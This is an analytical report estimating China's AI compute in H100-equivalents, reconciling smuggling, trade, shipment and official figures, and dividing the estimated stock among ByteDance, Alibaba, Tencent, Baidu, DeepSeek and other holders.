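Evidence from late 2026 is mixed on whether Megaspeed's chips went to China. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, though it hasn't said how many were there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If none of the chips went to China, Epoch AI's combined estimate should probably fall by around 100,000 H100e.

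On the other hand, Grunewald cites a report in The Information that a network of Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That is about 50% more than in all of Epoch AI's cases combined, although some of the chips may be the same. Grunewald's figures for Thailand also make the Supermicro allegations look more credible. The Bangkok firm that reportedly received the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts to run them, and Thailand's data centers have only a few hundred megawatts in total.

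Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on finding smugglers. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The Supermicro servers cost about $17,700 per H100e, and at that price the missing $3.2 billion would have bought about 180,000 H100e. Because Malaysia is only one route, this figure makes totals near the bottom of the published ranges less likely. But two trading partners' records seldom match exactly, and some of the servers may not have contained AI chips.

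*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a much larger figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China. That much power would run 1.0 million H100e if the chips are H100s and 1.8 million if they are Blackwells. Both numbers would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling.

This estimate is easier to reconcile with Epoch AI's than it seems, because it includes most of 2026. If smugglers brought in as much compute in 2026 as Epoch AI estimates for 2025 (480,000 H100e), the running total would be about 1.1 million H100e. Nanos and colleagues also find at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in 2026, but not all of those servers went to China. Much of their evidence is in data they sell to subscribers.

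### Does China have 5% or 10% of the world's compute?

Epoch AI has published both figures. Its estimate of "just over 5%" covers chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, but only Nvidia and AMD chips that they bought officially, plus Huawei's. Adding the missing parts one at a time closes most of the gap:

| What the count includes | Million H100e | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
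| Official Nvidia and AMD purchases, plus Huawei | 1.16 | 5.8% |
| Also the other Chinese designers | 1.37 | 6.8% |
| Also smuggled chips, using ChinaTalk's median | 1.82 | 9.0% |
| The same, using Epoch AI's median instead | 2.03 | 10% |

The world total is 20 million H100e in the first row and 20.2 million in the others, which add the chips from smaller Chinese designers that Epoch AI's total leaves out. Epoch AI's total already includes the smuggled chips, since they were among Nvidia's sales.

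Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, launched in October 2026, estimates that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 is in China. It uses customs records to estimate where chips ended up, and adds the chips China makes itself. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, explains that using customs records works because almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging. According to 何, China's share by number of chips is 18%. The average chip in China therefore has about half the arithmetic performance of the average chip elsewhere.

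Customs records may capture some of the smuggled chips. Importing them breaks American law but not Chinese law, so importers have less reason to hide them from Chinese customs. That would help explain why the result is so close to the last row of the table. But the explorer's data extend into 2026, when the world total was much larger, so the same percentage represents more chips. At the growth rate that Bogaart and colleagues report, the world had about 31 million H100e by the middle of 2026, and 10% of that is 3.1 million.

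### IDC's 2.2 million Nvidia cards

The market research firm IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, Nvidia supplied roughly 2.2 million of them and Chinese companies 1.65 million. AMD supplied 160,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*.

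One year's shipments should be smaller than the total for all years. For the Chinese designers they are, but for Nvidia and AMD they are not:

| Designer | IDC, 2025 only | ChinaTalk, legal sales in all years |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 1,931,000 |
| AMD | 160,000 | 35,500 |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 1,250,000 |
| T-Head | 256,000 or 265,000 | 470,000 |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 200,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 170,000 |
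| Other Chinese designers | about 345,000 | 355,000 |

The difference for Nvidia is too large to come from rounding. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s over the chip's life, at about $12,000 each. At that price, 2.2 million H20s in one year would have cost $26 billion, and legal sales stopped in April of that year. President Trump lifted the ban in July, but Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese government then told companies to stop ordering.

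Neither IDC nor Epoch AI has explained the difference, but there are three likely causes:

- **Timing.** IDC's figures describe the server market. A chip that Nvidia sold to a server manufacturer in late 2024 could have reached its final owner in 2025.
- **Smuggling.** IDC may have counted some smuggled chips, of which Epoch AI estimates there were 280,000 in 2025.
- **Other cards.** Nvidia also sold less powerful cards in China, such as the L20, that ChinaTalk's list doesn't include.

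Timing and smuggling probably do not explain the whole gap. Even if every H20 ever sold had reached its owner in 2025, adding 280,000 smuggled chips would bring the total to only 1.78 million, leaving 420,000 cards unexplained. The real unexplained number must be larger, because many H20s were already running in 2024. A broader definition of an AI card seems the most likely explanation for the rest, especially since AMD's figure is also too high.

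If the 420,000 extra cards were H20s, the conflict hardly affects the total, because at 0.15 H100e each they would add only 63,000 H100e. If they were smuggled Blackwells, they would add about a million H100e, but smuggling in 2025 would then have been near the top of Epoch AI's range.

Market shares by number of cards are also a misleading measure of how much compute each firm supplied. If all of Nvidia's 2.2 million cards were H20s, they were equivalent to 330,000 H100s (H100e). Huawei's 812,000 cards provided about 455,000 H100e, assuming the same mix of 910Bs and 910Cs as in ChinaTalk's count. On paper, Huawei would then have supplied more compute than Nvidia with little more than a third as many cards.

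### Estimating the stock from demand

ChinaTalk also published an estimate that starts from what Chinese AI systems need. It came to 2.8 million H100e, almost the same as the supply count including rented compute, and the two analysts didn't compare numbers until they had finished. The calculation has four steps:

1. Chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendations and other finished systems need about 237,000 H100e of continuous work.
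2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so this work requires 237,000 ÷ 0.55, or about 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. Each training chip provides 2,336 hours, because it runs for four months at 80% use, so training requires about 128,000 H100e.
4. These add up to about 558,000 H100e. Only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, so the whole stock is 558,000 ÷ 0.2, or 2.8 million.

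The answer depends on the 20% used in the last step, which is an assumption based on conversations and a range that others have proposed. ChinaTalk considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. At 10% the stock would be 5.6 million H100e, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. Because the estimate could have matched almost any supply count, the match is weak support.

The calculation also seems to count idle chips twice. It divides 558,000 chips by 20%, which ChinaTalk defines as the share of chips doing anything at a given moment. But the 558,000 already includes idle chips, because step 2 adds capacity that is spare during quiet hours and step 3 allows for training chips that sit unused for eight months of the year.

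On average, about 271,000 chips would be in use at any moment, with 237,000 running finished systems and about 34,000 used for training (298 million chip-hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year). If 20% of the stock is in use on average, the stock would be only 1.4 million H100e. It would be 0.9 million at 30% use and 2.7 million at 10%.

Even a correct demand estimate wouldn't establish how much compute Chinese firms own, because Chinese developers can run the same work on chips they rent abroad. ChinaTalk's method doesn't separate owned chips from rented ones.

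### Official exaflop totals

The Chinese government publishes totals in exaflops, or billions of billions of operations per second. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to an official speech on the National Data Administration's website that put China's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. Converting this figure to H100e requires knowing the precision of the calculations, because the same chip does more operations per second with shorter numbers.

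| If the official figure is for | H100 performance (trillion operations per second) | China's total (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit calculations | 1,979 | 0.8 |
| 16-bit calculations | about 990 | 1.6 |
| 32-bit calculations, without the chip's specialized AI circuits | about 67 | 24 |

The last reading is impossible, since it exceeds the world total. Chinese agencies commonly quote AI compute at 16-bit precision, and on that reading the official total is fairly close to the count from parts. The match is mildly reassuring, but it isn't a proper test. The official figure doesn't come with a list of chips, so we can't tell whether it includes smuggled hardware, chips waiting for installation or older processors that ChinaTalk leaves out.

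The same problem affects the government's plans. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports a target about six times the 2025 total. That would equal about 5 million H100e if the target counts 8-bit operations, which is no more than Google already owns, or about 10 million if it counts 16-bit operations.

### Low, central and high totals

The table below combines the parts. For smuggling, it uses Epoch AI's estimate, which draws on more cases than ChinaTalk's. The table does not account for the newer evidence, which could raise or lower the number.

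| Million H100e | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.29 | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| Domestic chips | 0.56 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| **Owned at the end of 2025** | **1.5** | **2.0** | **3.0** |
| H200s imported in 2026 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Domestic chips added in 2026 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Chips smuggled in 2026 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| **Owned at the end of 2026** | **2.4** | **3.4** | **5.2** |

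The low and high totals for 2025 are not simple sums, because all three parts are unlikely to be at the same extreme. If their errors are independent, the distance from the central total is the square root of the sum of the squared distances:

low = 2.02 − √(0.06² + 0.37² + 0.34²) = 1.5 million

high = 2.02 + √(0.11² + 0.94² + 0.20²) = 3.0 million

The figures for 2026 are much rougher. In December 2025, the United States began allowing sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak arithmetic performance as the H100. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have entered mainland China since then.

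Domestic output depends mostly on Huawei. IDC's card counts and ChinaTalk's conversions imply that Chinese designers supplied about 600,000 H100e in 2025. The low case assumes they supply the same number in 2026, the central case 50% more and the high case twice as many. For smuggling, the low case assumes half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, the central case the same amount and the high case twice as much.

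The central total for 2026 may be too low. It implies about 2.7 million H100e at mid-year, compared with 3.1 million from the customs-based share, though both are within the range. The end-2025 totals are better for dividing among firms because they rest on actual counts and match the date of the American estimates. At 2.0 million H100e, all Chinese owners together had slightly less than Meta. At 3.0 million, they would have had more than Meta or Amazon but less than Microsoft.

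## How is China's stock divided among ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu?

China's four largest internet platforms together probably owned about half a million H100e at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and compute they rented abroad. That is nearly two-fifths of the compute from legal imports and Chinese chip designers. ByteDance probably had the most and Baidu the least, but the top three are so close that their order could easily be wrong.

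These figures are rough estimates pieced together from scattered evidence, because no complete breakdown seems to exist. When Epoch AI launched its ownership data in April 2026, it put all Chinese buyers in one category and left the split among them for future work. Neither Epoch AI's September data on AI developers nor ChinaTalk's count divides China's compute by firm.

### More chips than Meta, but far less compute

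The best count for individual Chinese buyers comes from Omdia, which estimates that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics. That was slightly more than Meta's 224,000.

The two companies' orders made up almost half of the legal Chinese market, at about 23% each. These shares are based on the estimate in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) that legal deliveries to China that year were roughly one million Nvidia GPUs.

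However, the Hoppers that Nvidia could legally sell in China in 2024 were H20s, which count as only about 0.15 H100e each, while Meta could buy the full-strength H100 and H200. The cost figures below use the earlier price estimates of $12,000 for an H20 and $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200.

| 2024 purchases | ByteDance or Tencent | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 230,000 | 224,000 |
| H100e per chip | 0.15 | 1 |
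| Compute (H100e) | about 34,000 | 224,000 |
| Approximate cost | $2.8 billion | $6.4 billion |

Meta spent a little over twice as much as either Chinese company and got more than six times as much compute. The gap is smaller for running trained models, where the H20's fast memory helps.

The conversion depends on every chip being an H20. If a tenth of ByteDance's 230,000 chips were full-strength Hoppers, whether smuggled or installed abroad, its 2024 purchases would come to about 54,000 H100e instead of 34,000. Omdia's published figures don't include the chips' destinations.

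### What the four firms spend

Chinese platforms' capex is easier to find than their chip counts, although ByteDance is private and its figures come from press reports. City AM's *TikTok owner eyes $23bn AI spend amid Nvidia chip uncertainty* gives ByteDance's 2025 capex and its first plan for 2026. Most of the other figures below are from NextFin News' *China's Tech Giants Pour Billions in AI Infrastructure in Q2*.

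| Firm | Earlier capex (yuan) | 2026 capex (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | about 150 billion in 2025 | plan of 160 billion, later raised to 200 billion |
| Alibaba | about 126 billion in the year to March 2026 | over 60 billion in the second quarter |
| Tencent | – | 52.8 billion in the second quarter |
| Baidu | about 3.8 billion in the second quarter of 2025 | 11.4 billion in the second quarter |

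Two of these entries are inferences. NextFin News reports that Alibaba and Tencent together spent more than 120 billion yuan in the quarter, and subtracting either of Tencent's two published figures leaves over 60 billion for Alibaba. Baidu's earlier figure is calculated from its reported growth of about 200%.

NextFin News ranks ByteDance first by planned annual spending. But ByteDance's planned 200 billion yuan would be 50 billion a quarter if spread evenly, which is less than Alibaba spent in the second quarter and about what Tencent spent.

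ByteDance may also have raised its budget again. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reported the increase in May and said that a larger share would go to domestic chips. Later that month, GMT Eight's *ByteDance's Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan* (2026) reported that the company was considering spending as much as $70 billion, or around 490 billion yuan. Memory prices have risen steeply, so part of any increase pays for more expensive parts rather than more chips.

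Converting this money into compute is harder than for American firms, because the price of an H100e varies so much with the chip:

- **Blackwell, for an American buyer:** about $16,000 per H100e
- **H200:** about $20,000
- **Huawei Ascend 910B:** about $48,000, using Blablová and Rahman's price of 120,000 yuan per chip
- **H20:** about $80,000 ($12,000 ÷ 0.15)

A Chinese platform that bought H20s got a fifth as much peak computing power per dollar as an American company that bought Blackwells. If ByteDance had the same ratio of capex to compute as Microsoft or Meta, its 150 billion yuan of capex would correspond to about 670,000 H100e. That would be a third of all the AI compute Chinese firms owned, which is very unlikely given the chips available in China.

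Capex can also understate the compute a platform uses. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the biggest American hyperscalers spent about eight times as much on AI infrastructure as China's top four companies. The commentary suggests that Chinese technology companies may rely as much on state-backed data centers as on their own, which would reduce their own spending. A count by owner would assign the chips in those data centers to someone else, even if Tencent or Alibaba runs work on them.

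### Where did ByteDance's 85 billion yuan go?

ByteDance spent roughly 85 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2025, according to a South China Morning Post report that Reuters summarized in *ByteDance to spend about $14 billion in Nvidia chips in 2026* (Rajan, 2025). Reuters couldn't verify the figure. City AM gives the same amount for ByteDance's 2026 budget for AI processors of all kinds, and the coincidence is a reason for some caution about both figures.

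At 7 yuan to the dollar, 85 billion yuan is about $12.1 billion, enough for a million H20s. ByteDance can't have bought that many in China in 2025 if the estimates of legal sales are right. ChinaTalk estimates that about 1.5 million H20s were sold in total, and TechIntelPro's *Omdia China Hyperscalers Push AI Innovation Despite GPU Limits* reports that Chinese firms bought over a million in 2024. That leaves at most about 500,000 for 2025, before American restrictions stopped sales in April.

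| ByteDance's share of the H20s sold in 2025 | Chips | Cost | Part of the 85 billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23%, as in 2024 | 115,000 | $1.4 billion | 11% |
| 40% | 200,000 | $2.4 billion | 20% |
| 100% | 500,000 | $6.0 billion | 49% |

Even the last row, which is impossible, accounts for only half of the money. A higher price per chip wouldn't change the result much. Omdia's figure for 2024 was $16 billion for those million chips, or up to $16,000 each, perhaps because it includes other server parts. At that price, the first row would rise to 15% and the last to 66%.

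Smuggled chips probably don't fill the gap either. Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 H100e were smuggled in 2025, which would have cost about $8.5 billion at the price of the Supermicro servers. If ByteDance bought 40% of the year's legal H20s, it would have needed more than the entire estimated smuggled supply to spend the other $9.7 billion.

Most of the 85 billion yuan therefore probably paid for compute outside China. "Spending on Nvidia chips" may well include renting them, since Chinese companies seem to budget for buying and renting together. City AM reports that ByteDance spends billions leasing overseas data centers to get legal access to Nvidia's best hardware. It leases from Oracle in Johor, for example.

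IDC's count of 2.2 million Nvidia cards in 2025, which The Decoder reported, points the other way because it is high enough for ByteDance to have bought a million H20s, but the count is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. The Standard's *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips The Information reports* says only that ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese company in 2025, which is consistent with every row of the table.

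In August 2025, Chinese regulators asked companies to halt new orders of Nvidia's AI chips, and they later reportedly barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centers.

Access to Nvidia's H200 could have quickly changed ByteDance's position. The company planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if it could buy H200s. The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026* gives a price of roughly $20,000 per chip, so that budget would buy about 710,000 H200s. These would provide about 710,000 H100e, over a third of all the compute Chinese firms owned at the end of 2025.

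Almost none of these planned purchases have happened. ByteDance intended to start with a trial purchase of about 20,000 H200s. In June 2026, eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* reported that about ten Chinese companies had American approval to buy H200s but had received none because Chinese officials discouraged the sales. Grunewald later estimated that there were only about 40,000 H200s in mainland China across all buyers.

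### ByteDance's Chinese chips

One campus in Inner Mongolia may hold more compute than all the Nvidia chips ByteDance has legally bought. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that by December 2025 the site had Huawei Ascend 910C chips with the compute of 123,000 Nvidia H100s, in four buildings with 221 megawatts of IT power. It lists ByteDance as both owner and user of the chips, but labels both entries "speculative".

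A 910C counts as about 0.77 H100e, so the site would contain around 160,000 of them. That is a quarter of all the 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count, which is a lot for one customer. Epoch AI dated the buildings' completion from satellite images, estimated their power from the cooling equipment, and converted that power into compute for the chip it thought most likely. It could be wrong about the type of chip or the owner.

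ByteDance buys from Huawei, whoever owns the Ulanqab chips. The News International's *China’s tech giants rewrite AI chip strategy as US restrictions mount* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report, lists Huawei and Cambricon as long-standing ByteDance suppliers. Chen (2026), in *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*, describes a reported plan by ByteDance to buy at least 50,000 inference chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai designer. If those chips match the average performance of Iluvatar's earlier ones, the order would add only about 9,000 H100e.

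China AI Dispatch's *The Third Supplier* explains ByteDance's use of several suppliers as protection against tighter export controls or the failure of any one Chinese designer. ByteDance is also developing its own inference chips, and GMT Eight cites a report that Qualcomm, an American chip designer, will supply it with millions of custom chips. These newer projects do not affect ByteDance's holding at the end of 2025.

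### Alibaba and its T-Head chips

Like Google, Alibaba has its own chip designer, T-Head, but on a far smaller scale. T-Head had sold about 470,000 chips by ChinaTalk's count, equal to 70,500 H100e, or less than 2% of the compute in Google's TPUs. IDC counted 265,000 chips for 2025 alone, which is more than half of that total and would be about 40,000 H100e.

Alibaba sells some of T-Head's chips to other companies, and its joint projects make ownership even less clear. Quartz (2026) reports that Alibaba and China Telecom, a state-owned telecom operator, launched a data center in Guangdong with 10,000 of T-Head's Zhenwu chips. At the average H100e per T-Head chip, the data center has only about 1,500 H100e.

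Omdia's published figures don't include Alibaba's Nvidia purchases, although Blablová and Rahman name Alibaba, along with ByteDance and Tencent, among the major buyers of H20s. The best clue to Alibaba's stock is a data center in Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing. In *Alibaba Zhangbei*, Epoch AI estimates that the site holds 32,000 H100e and, unlike at Ulanqab, is confident about the owner. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, shows that this figure represents 213,211 H20s, or 14% of all H20s sold legally in China. Only about half of the site was running at the end of 2025.

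Epoch AI's compute estimate for Zhangbei depends heavily on its assumption that the chips are H20s, which do little arithmetic for the electricity they use. The site has 169 megawatts of IT power, only a quarter less than Ulanqab, but is estimated to have a quarter of Ulanqab's compute. With Ulanqab's ratio of compute to power, Zhangbei would have about 94,000 H100e, three times the published figure.

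Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had set a long-term goal of 20 gigawatts of data center capacity, over a hundred times that of Zhangbei. On the day the new American rule on overseas data centers took effect, he warned investors that the company might lower that goal and cut its planned capital spending. According to The News International, Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia chips overseas, and is now moving part of its budget to T-Head and other domestic suppliers.

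### Tencent's prepayments

Tencent's spending in 2026 shows why capex is a poor guide to how much compute a firm holds on a given date. It paid 59.3 billion yuan in the second quarter, of which 51.4 billion, or 87%, was prepayment for computing power it had not yet received. The payments pushed its free cash flow below zero for the first time. NextFin News doesn't report how much of the prepaid compute Tencent will own and how much it will rent.

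Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. Its president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China". The News International reports that the company is considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips to Chinese suppliers. Half of the 30 billion yuan would buy about 44,000 H100e from Huawei at the 910B's old price, compared with about 130,000 at the American price of a Blackwell.

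Reports disagree about Tencent's main Chinese supplier. NextFin News cites industry surveys with forecasts that domestic chips will reach over 65% of Tencent's purchases, with Enflame supplying most of the training chips and Cambricon most of the inference chips. Reuters' sources say that Huawei is Tencent's largest domestic supplier and will remain so in 2027, even as Tencent increases its spending on Enflame chips. Huawei seems more likely to be the main Chinese supplier of Tencent's existing stock, because Enflame had shipped only about 80,000 chips to all customers by mid-2025, equal to 15,000 H100e.

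### Baidu

Baidu is the smallest of the four by almost any measure. Its capex in the second quarter of 2026 was about a fifth of Tencent's, even after tripling in a year. There is no published count of its Nvidia chips.

Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin, had sold about 200,000 chips by ChinaTalk's count, including 116,000 that IDC recorded in 2025. Together they amount to 25,800 H100e, but Baidu doesn't own them all. China AI Dispatch reports that Tencent is already a Kunlunxin customer and that ByteDance may become one. Baidu also buys from Huawei. According to Blablová and Rahman, Huawei sent engineers to major customers, including Baidu and Tencent, to help them move their software from Nvidia's chips.

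### Why cloud market shares don't help

Market research firms publish shares of China's AI cloud market for the same companies, and it is tempting to use them in place of the missing chip counts. They measure sales to outside customers, and the ranking changes with the type of sale. KrASIA's *Who leads China’s AI cloud race?* describes three companies that each claimed first place in 2025:

- ByteDance's cloud division, Volcano Engine, advertised a 46.4% share of the use of large models on public clouds.
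- Alibaba counted total revenue, including rented GPUs and other services.
- Baidu cited the number and value of its contracts for large model projects.

Another count, which covered only models that companies had developed themselves, put Alibaba's Qwen ahead of ByteDance's Doubao, with 17.7% to 14.1%.

ByteDance's 46.4% share of public-cloud use leaves out its own apps, which probably account for most of the use of its models. IDC counted 536.7 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads or writes) on public clouds in the first half of 2025, or about 3 trillion a day, of which ByteDance processed 1.4 trillion. The company said its Doubao models were processing over 16.4 trillion a day in total, so the public-cloud figure covered less than a tenth of their use. City AM puts the daily total at more than 30 trillion by October.

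Alibaba's customers can also run its freely available models on their own servers, and that use doesn't show up in Alibaba's cloud revenue. TechIntelPro reports that the platforms kept their H20s mainly for internal projects, so a firm could own many of these chips and earn almost nothing from renting them to cloud customers.

### A rough division

The ranges below are an original construction, not published estimates. They cover chips owned in mainland China at the end of 2025 and leave out smuggled ones, because Epoch AI and other analysts don't know which companies have them. Each holding has up to four parts:

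1. **Legal Nvidia chips.** ChinaTalk's count comes to 440,000 H100e for all buyers. ByteDance's and Tencent's 2024 purchases were each about 8% of that. The low case assumes they bought as much again in all other years, for a total of 15%. The central case uses their 23% share of 2024 deliveries, raised to 25% for ByteDance as the largest buyer in 2025. For Alibaba, the low case treats the Zhangbei site as all of its Nvidia chips, and the central case treats it as about half of them. Baidu's central 5% is about a fifth of Tencent's share, in line with their capex.
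2. **Chips from the firm's own designer.** Alibaba and Baidu keep half, three-quarters or all of T-Head's and Kunlunxin's output.
3. **Huawei chips.** ByteDance owns none, half or all of the Ulanqab compute. Half isn't a realistic outcome, but it gives even odds to the two that are. The other firms' figures are guesses of 0% to 10% of Huawei's total output of about 700,000 H100e.
4. **Other Chinese chips.** ByteDance has a quarter, half or all of Cambricon's output, and Tencent has half or all of Enflame's.

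Each cell shows the low, central and high case, in thousands of H100e unless marked as a percentage.

| | ByteDance | Tencent | Alibaba | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of legal Nvidia chips | 15 / 25 / 35% | 15 / 23 / 30% | 7 / 15 / 25% | 2 / 5 / 10% |
| Legal Nvidia chips | 66 / 110 / 154 | 66 / 101 / 132 | 31 / 66 / 110 | 9 / 22 / 44 |
| Own designer's chips | – | – | 35 / 53 / 71 | 13 / 19 / 26 |
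| Huawei chips | 0 / 62 / 123 | 7 / 35 / 70 | 0 / 0 / 35 | 0 / 14 / 35 |
| Other Chinese chips | 11 / 22 / 44 | 8 / 15 / 15 | – | – |
| **Total** | **77 / 194 / 321** | **81 / 151 / 217** | **66 / 119 / 216** | **22 / 55 / 105** |
| Share of China's 1.37 million H100e | 6 / 14 / 23% | 6 / 11 / 16% | 5 / 9 / 16% | 2 / 4 / 8% |

The denominator in the last row includes only legal imports and domestic chips, to match the holdings. The central estimates of the holdings add up to 519,000 H100e, or 38% of that total. The four high cases are very unlikely to all be true, because their Nvidia shares add up to 100%, which would leave no Nvidia chips for any other Chinese buyer.

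ByteDance's first place depends on the Ulanqab campus. The central estimate of ByteDance's stock is 132,000 H100e without the campus, which is less than Tencent's 151,000, and 255,000 with all of it. Even the higher figure is less than half of what xAI owned.

Smuggled chips could also change the firms' ranking. A firm with a tenth of the smuggled chips that Epoch AI estimates would have another 66,000 H100e, more than Baidu's total in the central case. The estimates in the Huawei row are even less well supported. The central case assigns the four platforms about 110,000 H100e of Huawei's chips, which leaves about 590,000 with other owners. If the platforms bought half of Huawei's output, their combined holding would be about 760,000 H100e, or 55% of the total.

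## What do DeepSeek, Huawei and China's other holders have?

Owners other than the four big platforms probably hold around 60% of China's AI compute. DeepSeek, the most famous of them, had only about 6,000 to 28,000 H100e at the end of 2025, at most 1.4% of the Chinese total. Huawei's campus at Horinger was about that size then and has since quadrupled. The owners of most of the rest are not publicly known, though much of it is probably in data centers that local governments and state-owned companies built.

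### DeepSeek's famous training run

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng ran before founding the lab in 2023. High-Flyer had already built two supercomputers, according to 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). The first had 1,100 GPUs, and the second, two years later, had about 10,000 Nvidia A100s (3,100 H100e).

In a December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek said that training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, or about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the run cost $5.576 million. In *Written Testimony* to the House science committee, Allen points out that this price covers only the final, successful run. It leaves out the hundreds of earlier experiments and the cost of running the finished model.

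A training run's cost and GPU-hours don't show how many chips a lab has. The same 2.788 million GPU-hours could come from 2,048 chips in 57 days or from 20,000 chips in six. DeepSeek reported using a cluster of 2,048, but that is only a minimum for its total, because other chips could have been running experiments or answering users at the same time. The $2 per GPU-hour is a rental price. Buying the 2,048 chips at $25,000 to $32,000 each, the price range for an H100 in 2024, would have cost $51 million to $66 million, about ten times as much as the run.

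Estimates of DeepSeek's whole fleet in early 2025 differed widely. SemiAnalysis thought that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 Hopper chips: 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. At 0.15 H100e per H20, those chips come to 24,500 H100e, or about 28,000 with the older A100s. A speaker in Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek* put the fleet at around 10,000 A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s, or about 6,000 H100e. The speaker argued that DeepSeek takes compliance seriously. If so, it would have no H100s in China, because American rules barred their sale there.

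### The leaked investor meeting

In spring 2026 Liang answered questions from investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round, and a purported transcript spread on the Chinese internet in July. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports, from minutes of the meeting, that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series GPUs, and that most of the hardware had arrived in the previous two months. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) cites the transcript for an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which Liang considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series (Blackwell) chips.

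Zhang notes that neither DeepSeek nor Liang had vouched for the minutes when the reports appeared, and Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, write that Bloomberg hadn't verified the transcript either. However, their sources said that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because the online reports frustrated Liang. That makes it unlikely that someone invented the whole document, but it doesn't confirm any particular number. The partial translation in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026) contains no chip counts.

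If "H-series" means H100s or H200s, DeepSeek had about 20,000 H100e. If it means H20s, DeepSeek had only 3,000, which is hard to believe because the V3 cluster alone had 2,000. The Huawei chips would be about 10,000 H100e by Liang's ratio, or 12,000 if they were all Ascend 910Cs. It is unclear whether the 20,000 already includes them, so DeepSeek's total in spring 2026 was about 20,000 H100e if it does and 30,000 to 32,000 if it doesn't.

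If most of the hardware was new, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H-series equivalents at the end of 2025. This is much closer to the lower of the two earlier estimates than to SemiAnalysis's. Both estimates could still be roughly right if High-Flyer kept a large part of the shared fleet for itself. Liang was also asking for money to buy compute, so he had a reason to stress how little DeepSeek had.

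According to the minutes, DeepSeek also believes it has achieved results comparable to those of leading American companies with about a twentieth of their computing power. A twentieth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would be 87,000 H100e, over four times the 20,000 given in the minutes, so the comparison probably refers to the compute needed for a given result, not to the size of the fleets.

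### Is the Huawei figure plausible?

Cunningham tested whether 16,000 Ascend chips could handle DeepSeek's workload. They would fill about 42 of Huawei's 384-chip systems and draw about 23 megawatts. DeepSeek's revenue and prices suggest that its paying customers use 3 trillion to 10 trillion tokens a day, not counting the free chatbot. Cunningham estimates that the chips could realistically process 11 trillion to 17 trillion tokens a day with V4 Flash, DeepSeek's lighter model, or 3.1 trillion to 4.8 trillion with the larger V4 Pro.

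The fleet could therefore plausibly serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of its post-training, the later stage of training in which a model mostly generates answers and learns from the good ones. But this is a weak test of whether DeepSeek has 16,000 chips, because at those speeds about 3,000 to 15,000 chips would be enough if every customer used Flash, and 10,000 to 52,000 if every customer used Pro.

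The analysis also doesn't show that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for pre-training, the first and most expensive stage. Nvidia's advantage is much larger at that stage, and Cunningham thinks DeepSeek still reserves its Nvidia chips for the most important runs. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips no earlier than the fourth quarter of 2026.

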